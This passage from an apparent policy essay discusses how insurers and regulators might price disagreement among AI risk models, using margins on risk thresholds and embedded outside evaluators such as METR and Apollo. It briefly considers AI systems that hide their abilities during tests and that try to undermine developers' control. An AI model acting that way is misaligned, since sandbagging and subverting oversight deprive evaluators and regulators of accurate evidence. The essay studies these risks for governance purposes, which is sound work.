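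Neither method adds a charge for disagreement. Insurers can tolerate this partly because hurricane models draw on more than a century of storm records and on engineers' studies of how buildings fail. Insurers also revise their models after bad seasons. An underwriter of AI liability could use the same arithmetic but would have far less reason to trust the inputs.

### AI liability cover in 2026

Many ordinary liability policies were written before insurers thought about AI, and neither insurers nor customers can be sure whether they cover it. Some insurers have responded with exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude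 AI liabilities. Insurers exclude a risk when customers will not pay a loading high enough for them to cover it.

Other companies sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges cover of up to $50 million. An insurer can price these risks because testers can measure how often a tool makes mistakes and repeat the test after an update.

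The largest developers face larger claims. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

Some proposals would have governments cover the extreme losses, and two American programmes offer precedents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a large nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private cover, and all the owners share the cost of a worse accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. For terrorism, the Treasury pays 80% of insurers' losses above a deductible, and the programme stops at $100 billion a year. (This is the programme whose imagined attacks Carpenter and colleagues took as their model for AI.)

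### When the insurer could not pay

A loading works only for losses that the insurer can pay. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold about $700 billion in capital worldwide, and they also need it to cover their other risks.

Suppose an AI accident would cost $5 trillion, the developer's policy has a limit of $5 billion, and two models put the annual chance at 0.01% and 1%:

| | Expected damage per year | Expected claim per year |
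|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | $500 million | $0.5 million |
| Higher estimate | $50 billion | $50 million |

Even if the insurer charged for the worse model in full, the developer would pay only a thousandth of the expected damage under that model. A larger loading for ambiguity would not close this gap, because the insurer is uncertain only about whether it will lose its own $5 billion. Bankruptcy law creates the same gap between expected damage and what the developer pays when the developer has no insurance.

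Two legal proposals aim to make developers pay, before a disaster happens, for the risk of harm they couldn't compensate afterwards. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating the Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes letting courts award punitive damages in smaller cases if the developer had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. Insurers would then have a reason to price the larger risk, because they could lose money on it even if the disaster never happened. The proposal depends on smaller cases occurring first and on a court being able to connect them with the larger danger.

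*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a compulsory fee based on a survey of experts. Much of the money would go to safety research. This suits extinction risk better than ordinary insurance does, because the fee pays for prevention, while no one would survive extinction to collect a payout. The fee would be hard to set, since the two estimates above give expected damage of $500 million to $50 billion a year, and rewarding experts for honest answers cannot make them agree.

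### A margin on a risk threshold

A safety rule can account for disagreement among models by requiring a margin instead of a payment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. In such a system, regulators would apply the margin when they make this comparison.

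For example, suppose a regulator will approve a project only if its annual chance of causing a specified disaster is at most 0.1%. It has three estimates:

| Source of the estimate | Annual chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.04% | 60% |
| Outside reviewer | 0.08% | 30% |
| Model in which the AI system hides its abilities during tests | 0.30% | 10% |

The project passes on the developer's figure and also on the weighted average, which is 0.078%. It fails if the regulator uses ES over the worst 20% of the model weight:

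(10 × 0.30% + 10 × 0.08%) / 20 = 0.19%

This is 4.75 times the developer's estimate. If extra precautions reduced all three estimates in the same proportion, the developer would have to lower its own estimate to about 0.021% to meet the nominal limit of 0.1%.

The developer could also pass with less effort by making hidden abilities much easier to detect. If that cut the third estimate to 0.10%, the outer ES would fall to 0.09% and the project would meet the limit, even though the developer's own estimate had not changed. This kind of margin gives developers a reason to work on the problem that causes the disagreement, which a uniformly stricter limit would not do.

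It also gives the developer a reason to argue about weights, since moving five percentage points of weight from the third model to the developer's model would reduce the outer ES from 0.19% to 0.135%.

### What the EU code and developers' frameworks require

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in a system's abilities, tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Signatories may also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

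The code gives no number or formula for the margin. Signatories may express risk as a score, a position in a matrix or a probability distribution, so they do not need to give a probability. They must also use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the code does not define that term. Two signatories could therefore both say they had complied while allowing for very different amounts of model error.

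Developers' own frameworks mostly set limits on what an AI system can do, not on the probability of harm. They usually add a margin by setting a warning level below the dangerous one. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, tests were meant to give a warning while a dangerous system would still need about six times as much effective computing power. Touzet and colleagues describe ability scores as inputs to a risk model, not outputs. Without such a model, nobody can calculate how much a margin of this sort reduces the chance of catastrophe.

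A warning level also works only if evaluators can tell when a system has reached it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked Anthropic's August 2026 account of the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the systems in question was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic about the danger and still disagree about how much margin was left.

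### What outside reviewers can see, publish and block

Banks ask people who did not build a model to challenge it, and supervisors can withdraw permission to use it. AI developers have also begun to admit outside reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from METR would receive "employee-like access", with company laptops and office space. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

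OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organisations taking part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people spent four months studying whether AI systems try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's researchers.

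| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team does | Its risk assessments, with no veto | Narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
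| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Its findings, possibly after a delay | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | One report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

None of these reviewers can block a release. Their power comes from what they publish, which is restricted. Apollo Research can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not learn what it finds there. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's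 board will receive the full report.

These arrangements are narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with his pledge of "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of reviewers but also concludes that the arrangements fall short of the pledge.

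Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's reviewers will also look at parts of its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a reviewer examines how likely the argument is to be sound. But safety cases do not aim to estimate the likelihood of harm, as Touzet and colleagues note, so a regulator would still have no figure to add a margin to.

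Apollo's work shows why a reviewer should check how the claims in an argument depend on one another. Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, no model has attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence of safety. Treating the four claims as independent layers of protection would therefore overstate overall safety.

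Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large study at Anthropic, which shows how an outsider can measure model uncertainty. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. On Anthropic's own index of AI ability, they estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they changed the method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval covers uncertainty within one method and leaves out slower rates that other reasonable methods produce.

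Readers cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. The work began in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. A regulator could reasonably set a larger margin when a developer withholds evidence, which would at least penalize secrecy.

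### Independence and who pays for it

The comparison with banks has a serious weakness, because METR may not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, and because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

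A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they have legal powers to respond if it ignores them. But their findings about a particular American bank are normally confidential, whereas METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic. That could deter a company that depends on public trust, though the company still decides whether to keep taking the risk.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, only free use of its AI systems. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. This protects their independence, but their other funding may not pay for review on the scale that banks receive. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion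 in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent reviewers and no standard for what they should see.

A charge on developers could fill this gap. The OCC pays for its work largely with fees from the banks it supervises, which do not choose their examiners. A similar fee on AI developers, collected by a public body, would pay for evidence about which models are wrong. That evidence is worth more when credible estimates disagree more, so the case for linking the fee to the spread of those estimates is stronger than the case for putting the money in a reserve.

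### The objection about false precision

Any numerical charge for model uncertainty depends on quantities that nobody knows how to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. A margin of 0.15 percentage points could make matters worse if it persuaded people that somebody had measured the uncertainty.

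The usual reply is that leaving out the charge for model uncertainty sets it at zero. This is correct when the rule is a numerical limit. A regulator that approves every project with an estimated risk of catastrophe below 0.1% treats a hasty guess of 0.09% the same as a well-tested estimate of 0.09%. A charge of zero is as precise as any other figure and much harder to defend.

The reply is weaker where the rule has no numerical limit. A regulator can also demand another test, postpone a decision or forbid a type of system, and each of these penalizes uncertainty without quantifying it. For a system that might cause extinction, such a rule could be easier to defend than a margin based on invented weights. The regulator would still need a reason to stop one project and not another, and the same uncertain estimates would influence that choice.

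A regulator that uses a number can avoid some of the false precision by treating it as a policy choice. The Basel Committee raises a bank's capital multiplier in fixed steps as the bank's model fails more often, and a bank can follow that rule without believing that the steps measure its model risk exactly. In the example above, the regulator could require the developer's estimate to be at most one-fifth of the limit unless the developer resolves the disagreement about hidden abilities. This rule would suggest less false precision than a limit of 0.021%.
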